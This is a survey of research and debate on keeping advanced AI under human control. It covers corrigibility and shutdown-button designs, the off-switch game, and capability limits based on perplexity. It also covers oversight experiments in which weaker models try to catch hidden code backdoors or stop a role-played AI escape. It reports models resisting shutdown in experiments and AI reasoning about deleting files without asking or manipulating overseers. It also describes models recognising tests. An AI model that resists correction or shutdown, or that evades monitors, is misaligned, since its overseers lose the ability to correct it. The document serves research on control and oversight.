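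Narayanan and Kapoor write in their guide that a reader can consistently accept their view of the economy and reject their view of safety. Their argument about safety depends on whether control works without alignment. They said this "doesn't even seem particularly hard", but became less confident a year later.

### The view in late 2026

After several incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' control, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) that controlling AI agents was "not a solved problem". They admitted that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, had underestimated how fast AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity, and had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies are developing and testing AI. The last admission is significant because in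 their 2025 guide they had placed the risks in deployment and concluded that people need not worry so much about the speed of development.

Kapoor and Narayanan still think extra spending on control is likely to achieve more than the same spending on alignment. They want researchers to find better methods for controlling increasingly capable agents, developers to turn known methods into usable tools, and companies to reorganise so that staff use those tools. They are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace with capability if people make these investments. This claim is more conditional than the one they made in 2025, and easier to defend.

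Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the broader view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a new research organisation, STABL, in November. They chart opinions about AI by how seriously people take its power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles that slow its effects. In one corner are those who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, a group that includes many heads of AI companies and some of their fiercest critics. In the opposite corner are those who want to protect existing institutions from change. Kapoor and colleagues take both the technology and the obstacles seriously, and think institutions can provide stability but need serious reform.

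Kapoor and colleagues want a broad set of defences against AI risks, with alignment as only one part. They call resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and keep functioning, the most neglected part and say it "must become central". Their 2025 essay gives examples such as early-warning systems, compulsory incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and stronger defences against cyberattack. These measures would help whether the harm came from an accident, a criminal or a misaligned AI, so people can adopt them without first agreeing on which danger is greatest.

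But resilience works only against failures that leave people able to respond. Some of the proposals could also make matters worse if the pessimists are right. Narayanan and Kapoor favour competition and openly available models, because a society that depends on a few companies is vulnerable when one of them fails. They acknowledge that these policies might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and advise governments to pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course.

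Governments would need some warning that they should do so. Kapoor and colleagues plan to test regularly, as models improve, whether AI can carry out open-ended AI research, since AI that automated this research might advance much faster. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written. Narayanan and Kapoor had already conceded in their guide that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved this kind of self-improvement.

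## The argument that an AI can be designed to accept control

Locks, permissions and monitors restrain an AI whatever its goals are, but they have to become stronger as it becomes more capable. Some researchers would rather build an AI that has no reason to resist. The gap in capability between the AI and its overseers would then matter much less, because the AI would not use its advantage against them. But according to the instrumental convergence thesis, almost any goal gives an AI some reason to avoid shutdown, so designers would have to remove or outweigh that reason without making the AI useless.

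### What corrigibility requires

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gave the definition that most later work starts from. A corrigible AI tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive them. It repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports the damage. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it rewrites itself or builds other systems.

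To make the problem manageable, researchers studied an AI with a shutdown button. The AI should stop when someone presses the button, and should neither prevent a press nor cause one. Any system it builds should also obey the button. If no one presses the button, the AI should do its job. A simple program can meet these requirements easily because it cannot think of disabling the button or talking people out of pressing it.

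One obvious remedy is to penalise deception and tampering. Soares and colleagues object that an AI that could gain from misleading its programmers would look for a way to do so that the penalty's definition of deception didn't cover. They compare adding the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil.

Another remedy is to reward the AI for shutting down. Suppose it expects 10 points from finishing its task. If shutting down on request earns 4 points, the AI gains by preventing the request, and if it earns 15, the AI gains by provoking one, perhaps by doing something alarming. The AI is indifferent only when the reward is exactly 10, and the reward has to be adjusted whenever the number of points it expects from the task changes.

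A technique called utility indifference adjusts the reward automatically:

$$U=\begin{cases}U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button}\\ U_S+f & \text{if somebody does}\end{cases}$$

$U_N$ measures how well the AI does its ordinary task, and $U_S$ measures whether it shuts down properly. The correction $f$ makes the AI expect the same total utility whether or not the shutdown button is pressed. An AI with this objective shuts down on request, and it will not give up any expected utility to change the chance that the button is pressed.

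Soares and colleagues found two faults in this design. If the AI writes software for heavy machinery, it will not go to even slight trouble to make the machines obey the button, because $f$ makes up any points it would lose by failing to shut down fully. The AI also plans as if nobody will press the button, which can make it arrange its own shutdown. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. If the AI only watches the coin, it expects 5 points on average. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. Because the AI assumes the button will stay unpressed, it counts only the heads outcome and values this plan at 10 points.

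A later variant, causal indifference, corrects the first fault by making the AI prepare for both possibilities, but it gives the AI no reason to keep people properly informed. Soares and colleagues concluded in 2015 that nobody had a solution that met all their requirements.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that tries to benefit a person but is unsure what would benefit her, so it can learn something from her decision to switch it off. The robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her decide.

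Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to her and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −20. If she knows the true value, its options are worth:

| Robot's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Defer to the person | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

A robot that is unsure whether an action is good has reason to defer to a rational person, because she will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to her is never worse than acting without asking or switching itself off, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad.

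Now suppose the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, and that the human wrongly stops good actions one time in ten. Acting is worth 10 and deferring is worth only 9 on average, so the robot resists. Resisting is sometimes the right choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off.

There is a threshold between these cases. If she makes the wrong decision one time in ten, whether the action is good or bad, the robot stops deferring once it is more than about 95 per cent sure that the action is good. An AI that keeps learning what people want will tend to become surer and so have less reason to defer. This does no harm if its confidence is justified, but people need an off-switch most when it isn't. Soares and colleagues imagine an AI told to maximise people's inner satisfaction.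 It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, yet still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

Later work has relaxed the game's assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out what the AI will do for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) covers cases where the person and the AI each see only part of the situation, and finds that the AI may avoid shutdown even if the person is rational and shares its goal. Suppose an AI can see that a file is a useless duplicate but cannot show this to its user. The user would sensibly refuse to let it delete an unknown file, so the AI expects to serve their shared goal better by deleting the file without asking.

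The game also assumes that the robot's goal is to benefit the person. Developers can train a model to ask before it acts, but they cannot yet confirm that it asks because it is unsure what people want. It might ask only because asking earned approval in training.

### How present models respond to orders to stop

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks many arguments that an AI would resist shutdown leave out the effect of the order itself on the AI's decision. An urgent order to stop is evidence that continuing would be dangerous, and an AI with even modest regard for people's wishes would take it into account. Thorstad compares this to his own dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. The dog is not perfectly obedient, but it is no danger to its owner. The analogy helps only if AI systems have some such regard for people, which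 pessimists doubt.

Thorstad also reviews an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models maths problems and announced a shutdown partway through. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An explicit instruction to comply cut the rate to 2 per cent or less for the OpenAI models, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining more clearly how to comply.

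Thorstad concludes that confusing instructions explain much of the behaviour, and that one task in which nobody could get hurt is weak evidence about catastrophes. This is reasonable, but the experiment is still not very reassuring, because an AI that stops only when people phrase the order well is not reliably corrigible. *ShutdownMod* (2026) offers a way to make such tests less narrow, by turning any record of an AI's work into a shutdown test.

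### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* asks what would guarantee that an AI with an off-switch leaves people no worse off. They call an AI "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: it shuts down fully whenever the person asks, along with any systems it has created.
- Vigilance: it ensures that the person asks for shutdown whenever, on the information she has, continuing would be worse than stopping.
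- Caution: shutting it down would leave people no worse off, on average, than a chosen neutral level.

They prove that such an AI is beneficial, meaning that its expected value to the person is at least neutral. When continuing looks worse than stopping, a vigilant person asks for shutdown and an obedient AI complies. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as stopping, and caution ensures that stopping is acceptable. Caution also rules out an AI that avoids shutdown by making itself indispensable.

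Carey and Everitt also compare an obedient AI that keeps its user vigilant with one that shuts down at the right times because it has worked out what the user wants. They describe a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what she says, yet always stops when stopping is best for her, so she gets good results without having control. If she came to value being obeyed for its own sake, the chatbot would still disobey her. The obedient AI would still serve her after that change, provided it did not make her less vigilant.

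Perfect vigilance is a demanding assumption. Suppose 99 per cent of an AI's plans are worth +1 and the rest are worth −1,000. Without oversight, the average plan is worth about −9. If a person stops 99 per cent of the bad plans, the average rises to about +0.89, but if she stops only 90 per cent, it is slightly below zero. Imperfect vigilance can therefore be enough, but how vigilant the person must be depends on how bad the worst plans are.

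Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that produces a shutdown-instructable AI whenever one is possible. But the algorithm needs the person's true values to determine whether she is vigilant and whether shutdown would harm her. As they acknowledge, anyone who could write those values down could instead build an AI to pursue them. Current methods only approximate this, such as by having AI advisers debate a plan in front of her or training an AI to prefer actions it can reverse. Even a shutdown-instructable AI might manipulate people in other ways. For example, Carey and Everitt suggest that it could cure cancer while talking people into giving it more computing power.

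### An AI with no preference about when it stops

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes a safeguard meant to work even if an AI has bad goals and doesn't care what people want. The AI would prefer one possible future to another only if it would be shut down at the same time in both. If it were going to be shut down at noon, it might prefer making 100 paperclips before then to making 50. But it would have no preference between being shut down at noon and at midnight, however many paperclips it could make by midnight.

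Thornley's AI has what economists call incomplete preferences, which is different from giving both futures the same score. If an AI scored both at 10 points, raising one to 10.1 would make the AI prefer it. Someone with incomplete preferences might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, although they prefer mint with chips to plain mint. Thornley defines lacking a preference as choosing at random, which developers can observe and train.

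Such preferences, together with some further conditions, imply that the AI will not give up points to change when it shuts down. Suppose it has an even chance of an early shutdown, and would score 5 points if shut down early and 10 otherwise. By giving up one point in either case, it could reduce the chance of early shutdown to 10 per cent. An ordinary AI would do so, because its average score would rise from 7.5 to 8.5. Thornley's AI compares the scores for each shutdown time separately. It would score 4 instead of 5 if shut down early and 9 instead of 10 otherwise, so it leaves the chance unchanged.

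Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues tested the idea in *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* (2026). They gave two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, repeated choices between shorter and longer tasks, and reduced the reward each time a model chose a length it had chosen before. The models could not see their earlier choices, so their best strategy was to choose at random. Qwen chose the longer task more than 99 per cent of the time before training and about half the time afterwards.

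The researchers then offered the models new choices in which they could pay to make an early shutdown less likely. Training reduced the average probability of paying from 62 to 30 per cent for Qwen and from 42 to 23 per cent for Llama. In an earlier test, a smaller Llama model influenced a human overseer 91 per cent of the time before training and 47 per cent after. Training can therefore instil some of the neutrality that Thornley wants. But these were small models answering written multiple-choice questions, and a rate of 47 per cent would be far too high for a safety device.

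Thorstad objects that an AI that is neutral about shutdown would waste opportunities. If it could collect one coin in a short run or 1,000 in a long one, it would choose the short run half the time and so collect about 500 on average. Thornley argues that such an AI could still be useful in practice, and Cullen and colleagues plan to test this. One of the researchers conceded in a discussion of the work that it guarantees nothing about other systems the AI might create. But exact copies would share the AI's neutrality, and the AI would not spend extra resources to create other systems in secret.

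### Five ranked goals

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an AI five separate goals in order of priority:

1. Wait for human approval.
2. Keep the off-switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid large or irreversible effects.
5. Do the task.

Each goal has a score, and obedience is weighted heavily enough that no gain on the task can make up for disobedience. For example, if waiting for approval scores 100, acting without it scores −100, and all the other goals together can change the total by at most 50, the AI will always wait.

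For a single decision, Nayebi proves that an AI that maximises this total will wait, preserve the switch and tell the truth. Unlike the off-switch game, the proof does not require a rational overseer, which is an advantage. But the AI waits for approval of every action, and Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that constant approval removes most of the benefit of automation. Nayebi also proves that a corrigible AI is not necessarily beneficial, since it can obey someone who makes bad decisions. To show that people would benefit, Nayebi adds Carey and Everitt's assumptions of vigilance and caution.

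A second theorem covers many decisions and allows for errors in what the AI has learned and how it plans. It limits the probability that the AI will ever act without approval, lie or do something irreversible. However, its conditions are very restrictive. An AI that values future rewards might disobey once if that would earn it more points for obedience later. To prevent this, the theorem requires the AI to value a reward in the next round at less than an eleventh of the same reward now. Later violations then hardly affect the total score, so small errors can permit them. If the AI values each round at a twelfth of the one before, the limit on the probability of failure over ten rounds is about 5.6 billion times the limit for one. The errors would have to be extremely small for the theorem to provide any assurance, and companies want agents that plan much further ahead.

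Developers would also need to measure all five goals accurately. Nayebi suggests using existing tests of truthfulness and measures of an action's impact, which work for conversations of about 4,000 tokens (roughly 3,000 words) but not yet for agents that work for hours. Nayebi considers the remaining difficulty an ordinary machine learning problem. MIRI would disagree, because it thinks training an AI to score well on a measure does not ensure that the AI adopts that measure as a goal.

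### Corrigibility as the only goal

Some researchers would go further and make corrigibility an AI's only goal. The AI would try to help its "principal", a particular person or group, find and fix the AI's flaws. It would do other work only because the principal asked, and it would not value human welfare, honesty or even its task for their own sake. Ordinary users would not have the principal's authority.

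Supporters argue that corrigibility is a much simpler training target than human values. They also think that narrowly missing this target would be less dangerous. An AI with slightly wrong values has a reason to protect them, but a mostly corrigible AI would let people correct it and might help them do so. Developers could then make it more corrigible in small steps, testing it in unfamiliar situations before increasing its intelligence.

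Thornley gives a reason to doubt that corrigibility is a simple target. An AI that avoids shutdown by manipulating its user is resisting control, but one that avoids it by satisfying her is not, and the difference depends on complex human preferences. A design that falls slightly short of this target is safe only if the AI's remaining flaws do not affect its willingness to be corrected. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that corrigibility runs counter to the instrumentally convergent behaviour that comes with general intelligence. If so, training that makes an AI better at overcoming obstacles may also make it less corrigible.

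Even if the proposal worked, a purely corrigible AI would obey a bad principal. If told to make a biological weapon, it would check that the principal understood the consequences and then make it. Supporters accept this risk and want wise, benevolent representatives to control the AI. Carey and Everitt think designers must sometimes limit what users can order. They also think control by a democratic process might be better, though it too could lead to harmful requests. Each limit on what users can order gives the AI a reason to refuse an order, so it would no longer be purely corrigible.

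### Relying on an AI's good will

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, doubts that people can keep a superintelligence submissive. At a Las Vegas conference in August 2025, CNN reported, he proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts. He knew of only one example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, a baby controlling its mother. He expected that most superintelligent "mothers" would not want to lose the instinct, because they would not want people to die.

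Hinton's proposal would make instrumental convergence useful to people, since an AI that cared about them would protect that goal like any other. But if developers got the goal slightly wrong, the AI would protect the flawed goal too. Hinton did not know how to make an AI care about people. A baby also has very limited control over its mother, as Yampolskiy's comparison implied. A mother raises her child to become independent, whereas people might need an AI's care for ever. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who spoke at the same conference, disagreed with Hinton's framing and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

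### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society's Future* (2026) describes a public argument in November 2026 among the heads of several AI companies about whether people should ever let a superintelligence decide for them. On 18 November Sam Altman of OpenAI said that people should not willingly hand over decisions about humanity's direction, even to far more capable systems. Later that month he proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that AI systems that built their own successors without human help might outpace people's ability to steer them.

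On 25 November, Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. It also cited earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, about letting AI make life-critical decisions.

Anthropic replied that it trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished governing a society from carrying out limited tasks. EconoTimes reports that he thinks AI could drive cars, design cancer drugs or build software from start to finish, but that greater efficiency or safety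 would not make its public decisions legitimate.

Axios stood by its report. The two accounts do not necessarily conflict, because employees can hold opinions their company does not share. Amodei's distinction is clear for a single car but less clear when limited tasks accumulate until, for example, AI runs a city's traffic, hospitals and power supply, and elected officials can no longer tell whether its advice is good.

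Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, wants enforceable rules. Microsoft is drafting a code that would prohibit AI systems from resisting shutdown, avoiding oversight or behaving differently when they detect a test. Such a code would require corrigibility, but developers would still have to find a way to achieve it. The AI researcher Gary Marcus also supported democratic oversight, but pointed out that ordinary people have little say in which potentially dangerous AI products companies release.

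## The argument that control is possible only up to a limit

People can control many of today's AI systems but may be unable to control a superintelligence. If so, control must start to fail at some level of capability in between. Some researchers and company leaders conclude that people should govern the gap in capability between AI and its overseers, and let AI advance only as far as the overseers can keep up. This takes restraint, which means not building AI above some level of capability, whether by choice, agreement or law.

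Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes restraint from safety progress, which is the ability to develop new capabilities safely, and risk evaluation, which is the ability to track and forecast the danger. Staying within a limit depends on all three, because developers must know when to stop, be able to stop, and have some way of making it safe to start again.

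### OpenAI's two principles

In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI saw little prospect of holding superintelligence back. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, in *Governance of superintelligence*, called stopping its creation "unintuitively risky and difficult", since it might take a global surveillance regime and even that could fail. On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman put more weight on restraint in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They still thought it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They proposed two principles:

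1. There should be limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow.
2. Before developers pass each capability threshold, they should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient.

Altman and Brockman think even a perfectly aligned AI would need limits. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that, even then, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". This resembles the argument that people could stop a loyal machine but could not understand it well enough to know when they should.

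The warning is hard to reconcile with part of the first principle. If a perfectly aligned AI could still be beyond control, better alignment alone does not justify loosening the limits. Better monitoring would justify it, as would overseers who understood more.

The proposal leaves most practical questions open. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check that developers obeyed it, or what would happen to those that did not. Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind, and they mention that OpenAI's own pause in training that September was costly. But Faisal notes that they give no timetable and assign no role to governments. Downes (2026), in a commentary also called *People must remain in control of the future*, considers the proposal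 a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That judgment is harsh, but until somebody supplies a number, a company could endorse both principles without changing its plans.

### Perplexity

OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text. If a model gives each next word a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. In general,

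$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the text, and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the actual token at position $i$. A model that gives one word a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8 also has a perplexity of 4, because the two probabilities multiply to 1/16, the same as 1/4 times 1/4. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

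The case for using perplexity comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026). In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argues that a model's intelligence comes mostly from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict a very large amount of text, and that other techniques mostly harness that intelligence. OpenAI measures the loss on some of its own code that it keeps out of the training data. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that this loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that models began solving open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1 while the models' abilities changed greatly.

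Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. One possible milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. Developers would also agree on ways to test models and check each other's safety claims, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

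Companies' perplexity scores aren't directly comparable if their models split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give the word "unhappy" a probability of 1/16. If one treats the word as a single token, its perplexity on that word is 16. If the other splits it into "un" and "happy" and gives each part a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, though the two predicted the word equally well. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, notes that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so an unadjusted comparison would place them closer to any limit. OpenAI staff replied that the adjustment is easy. Developers could, for example, measure the loss per character, but they would also need to use the same test text.

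### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing the company's loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss leaves out much of what makes models capable, developers can game it, and limiting it would push them towards other kinds of training.

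Loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards it for outputs that score well. In Kaplan's figures, as The Rupture Brief reports them, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds the same pattern over a longer period. The scores OpenAI shared changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all the progress between them came from later training and from models that reason before they answer. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed almost all of that progress.

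Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much a cap on perplexity would slow progress. The study covers 19 reasoning models with published weights, the numbers that make up a trained network. Among models with equal perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose by 6.9 points a year. The best such models, regardless of perplexity, gained 13.3 points a year. If the most advanced commercial models behave similarly, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result will transfer neatly. It might also overstate the effect of a cap, because developers who could not improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

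Kaplan thinks this shift towards reinforcement learning "may be a more dangerous path". The warning is worth taking seriously because reinforcement learning rewards any strategy that earns a high score, including ones nobody intended.

Ivanov gives an extreme example of gaming perplexity. A model that never outputs the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet it has infinite perplexity because it gives zero probability to any text containing a Z. Davidmanheim thinks most other measures would be easier to game. Such cheating would also have to be deliberate, and evaluators working inside the companies, whom Kaplan supports, would have some chance of noticing it.

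These objections refute the case for a limit based on perplexity alone, which Pachocki did not propose, but not the case for limits in general. Kaplan himself wants to prevent AI from improving its successors without human oversight.

### Leaving out one of three properties

Anthony Aguirre proposed a stricter limit in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), which he wrote before *Control Inversion*. He argues against building AI that combines three properties at or above the level of the most capable people: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at mental tasks). He thinks this combination is what makes people so effective, and what would allow AI to replace them.

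An AI that lacks at least one of the three can remain what Aguirre calls Tool AI, even if it is very powerful. A chess engine outplays its owner but can only play chess. A chatbot can discuss almost any subject, but if it has no access to other systems, a person must decide whether to act on its answers. A driverless car acts on its own, but only on the road.

Each missing property gives people a way to keep control. An AI without autonomy needs somebody to carry out its plans. Without generality, it does not know how to acquire power outside its own field, and if it lacks superior intelligence, its overseers can follow what it does. This fits Carlsmith's earlier list of conditions for seeking power, since an AI that cannot make or act on broad plans fails to meet several of them. Aguirre adds that the more capable a tool is, the more controllable engineers must make it. This is sensible,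 but it weakens the claim, because powerful tools then stay controllable only if engineers succeed in making them so.

To enforce the limit, Aguirre would cap the computation that developers use to train AI and to run it. The cap on running AI would stop it from operating too fast. Only a few companies make the specialised chips, so governments could check compliance through those companies and require security features in the chips. Developers who combined all three properties would be strictly liable for harm, even if they had been careful, while makers of more limited systems would have some protection from liability. Aguirre would eventually allow more independent AI, but only as a deliberate choice, once people know how to build it safely.

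One difficulty is that users can add a property that a model lacks. Giving a chatbot access to files and programs, for example, makes it more autonomous, so the limit has to cover how people use a model as well as how developers build it. Caps on computation also weaken as algorithms improve. If developers needed half as much computation each year for the same result, after three years a fixed cap would permit a model that once required eight times the cap. Perplexity has an advantage here because it measures the result of pretraining, which includes gains in efficiency.

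### Finding the limit in time

Developers cannot tell from a score or a list of properties where control will fail. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.70 to 0.68, but writes that he does not know what they will be and that developers may not be testing for them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

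There may also be little time to find out. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured the loss produced some of this pattern. Mowshowitz doubts that, but notes that the test used little data.

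Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares waiting for evidence of danger to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. The brakes may work less well than expected, and with AI, nobody knows where the edge is. If control is equally likely to fail at any loss between 0.75 and 0.65, developers who stop at 0.73 run a 20 per cent risk of having gone too far, and those who stop at 0.70 run a 50 per cent risk. Stopping earlier is safer, but it gives up more of what AI could do.

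Developers would have more warning if control weakened gradually. If monitors caught 99 per cent of planted faults in one model, 95 per cent in the next and 85 per cent in a third, developers could see the trend and stop. Experiments with weaker overseers test for such trends. But Pachocki expects current methods of checking alignment to become less reliable and models to recognise tests more often, so the measurements may be least trustworthy near the limit.

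Developers also need a way to show that it is safe to continue. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. If that is right, applying OpenAI's second principle strictly would stop progress indefinitely. Westover expects that commercial pressure will instead lead companies to continue with weak arguments and a stamp of approval.

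Some proposals limit the speed of progress and so depend less on knowing where control fails. Westover suggests, as a stopgap, that companies wait six months before using a new model for AI research. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He does want legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors. A speed limit gives overseers time to improve, but the gap between them and the AI will still widen if they improve more slowly.

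### Whether capability is the right thing to limit

Perplexity describes only the AI, but control also depends on its overseers and what they allow it to do. If one company confines a model to a single folder and checks its work, while another gives the same model free access to the company's network, the second company faces more risk even though the model's perplexity is the same. Perplexity also doesn't show which abilities an AI has. An AI that excels at proving theorems threatens control less than one that excels at breaking into computers or persuading people, even if both predict text equally well.

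An imperfect measure can still be useful. The law limits drivers' speed because police can measure it, even though safety depends on whether drivers can stop in time, which also depends on their brakes, their attention and the weather. A capability limit could work the same way if developers could not easily get the same dangerous abilities in another way. Kaplan objects that they could if the limit were based on perplexity.

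OpenAI's suggestion for the first threshold is closer to what matters, because it depends on whether people can still monitor what models do. For example, developers might continue only while their monitors caught 99 per cent of planted sabotage attempts. Passing this test would show that people could detect the AI's misbehaviour, though they would still need a way to stop it. Models that recognise when they are being tested could undermine the result. Perplexity is probably less vulnerable, since developers calculate it from a model's predictions of ordinary text. Developers therefore have reason to set limits on both perplexity and the monitors' detection rate.

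## How well weaker overseers can check stronger systems

Most optimists and pessimists about control agree that people could not control an AI if the capability gap were large enough. They disagree about how large the gap will become and how quickly control weakens as it grows. Nobody has yet faced a superintelligence, so researchers study smaller gaps, such as those between weak and strong AI models or between current AI and trained people.

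### Ratings and gaps

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play games in which an overseer tries to catch or stop an opponent that is usually more capable. They measured ability with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. The overseer's chance of winning is

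$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_A-E_O)/400}}$$

where $E_O$ is the overseer's rating and $E_A$ is the rating of the AI it oversees. Equal ratings give each side an even chance. An overseer that is 400 points behind wins about 1 game in 11, and one that is 800 points behind wins about 1 in 101.

A model that is 400 points more capable in general may not be 400 points better at a particular game. Engels and colleagues therefore gave each model two ratings in each game, one as an overseer and one as an opponent. They compared these with the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model was capable enough to play at all, then rise with general capability and level off.

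They first tried this on a simple game in which two players count to 21, each adding between one and four, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who starts with 1 and then brings the count to 6, 11 and 16 always wins, even against a superintelligence. The models' results roughly followed the expected pattern. Overseers are in a similarly strong position when a simple check is enough, as when a program verifies a mathematical proof line by line. But a manager has no such check for whether a business plan is honest.

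### Four oversight games

The main experiments used 14 models and four games. The table gives the overseer's estimated success when it is 400 points behind in general capability:

| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out, with other players, who is secretly working against them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two models is defending the right answer | 51.7% |
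| Backdoor Code | Notice a fault that another model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

The debate figure is the highest of the four, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. The other three figures are close to 1 in 11, the win rate a weaker player would have with a 400-point Elo gap in the game itself.

These percentages are extrapolations. The models' general ratings ran from 1,103 to 1,377, so no overseer tested was more than 274 points behind its opponent. Engels and colleagues fitted lines to the results and assumed they continued without levelling off. They also assumed the best possible chain of intermediate overseers, so a single direct check would do no better.

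Extra capability did not help overseers and opponents equally. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better overseers but hardly better opponents. In Mafia they were better at both, though overseers gained more. Backdoor Code was the worrying case, because capability helped opponents much more than overseers. Stronger opponents did better there because they were more likely to produce a fault that worked, not because their hidden faults were harder to notice.

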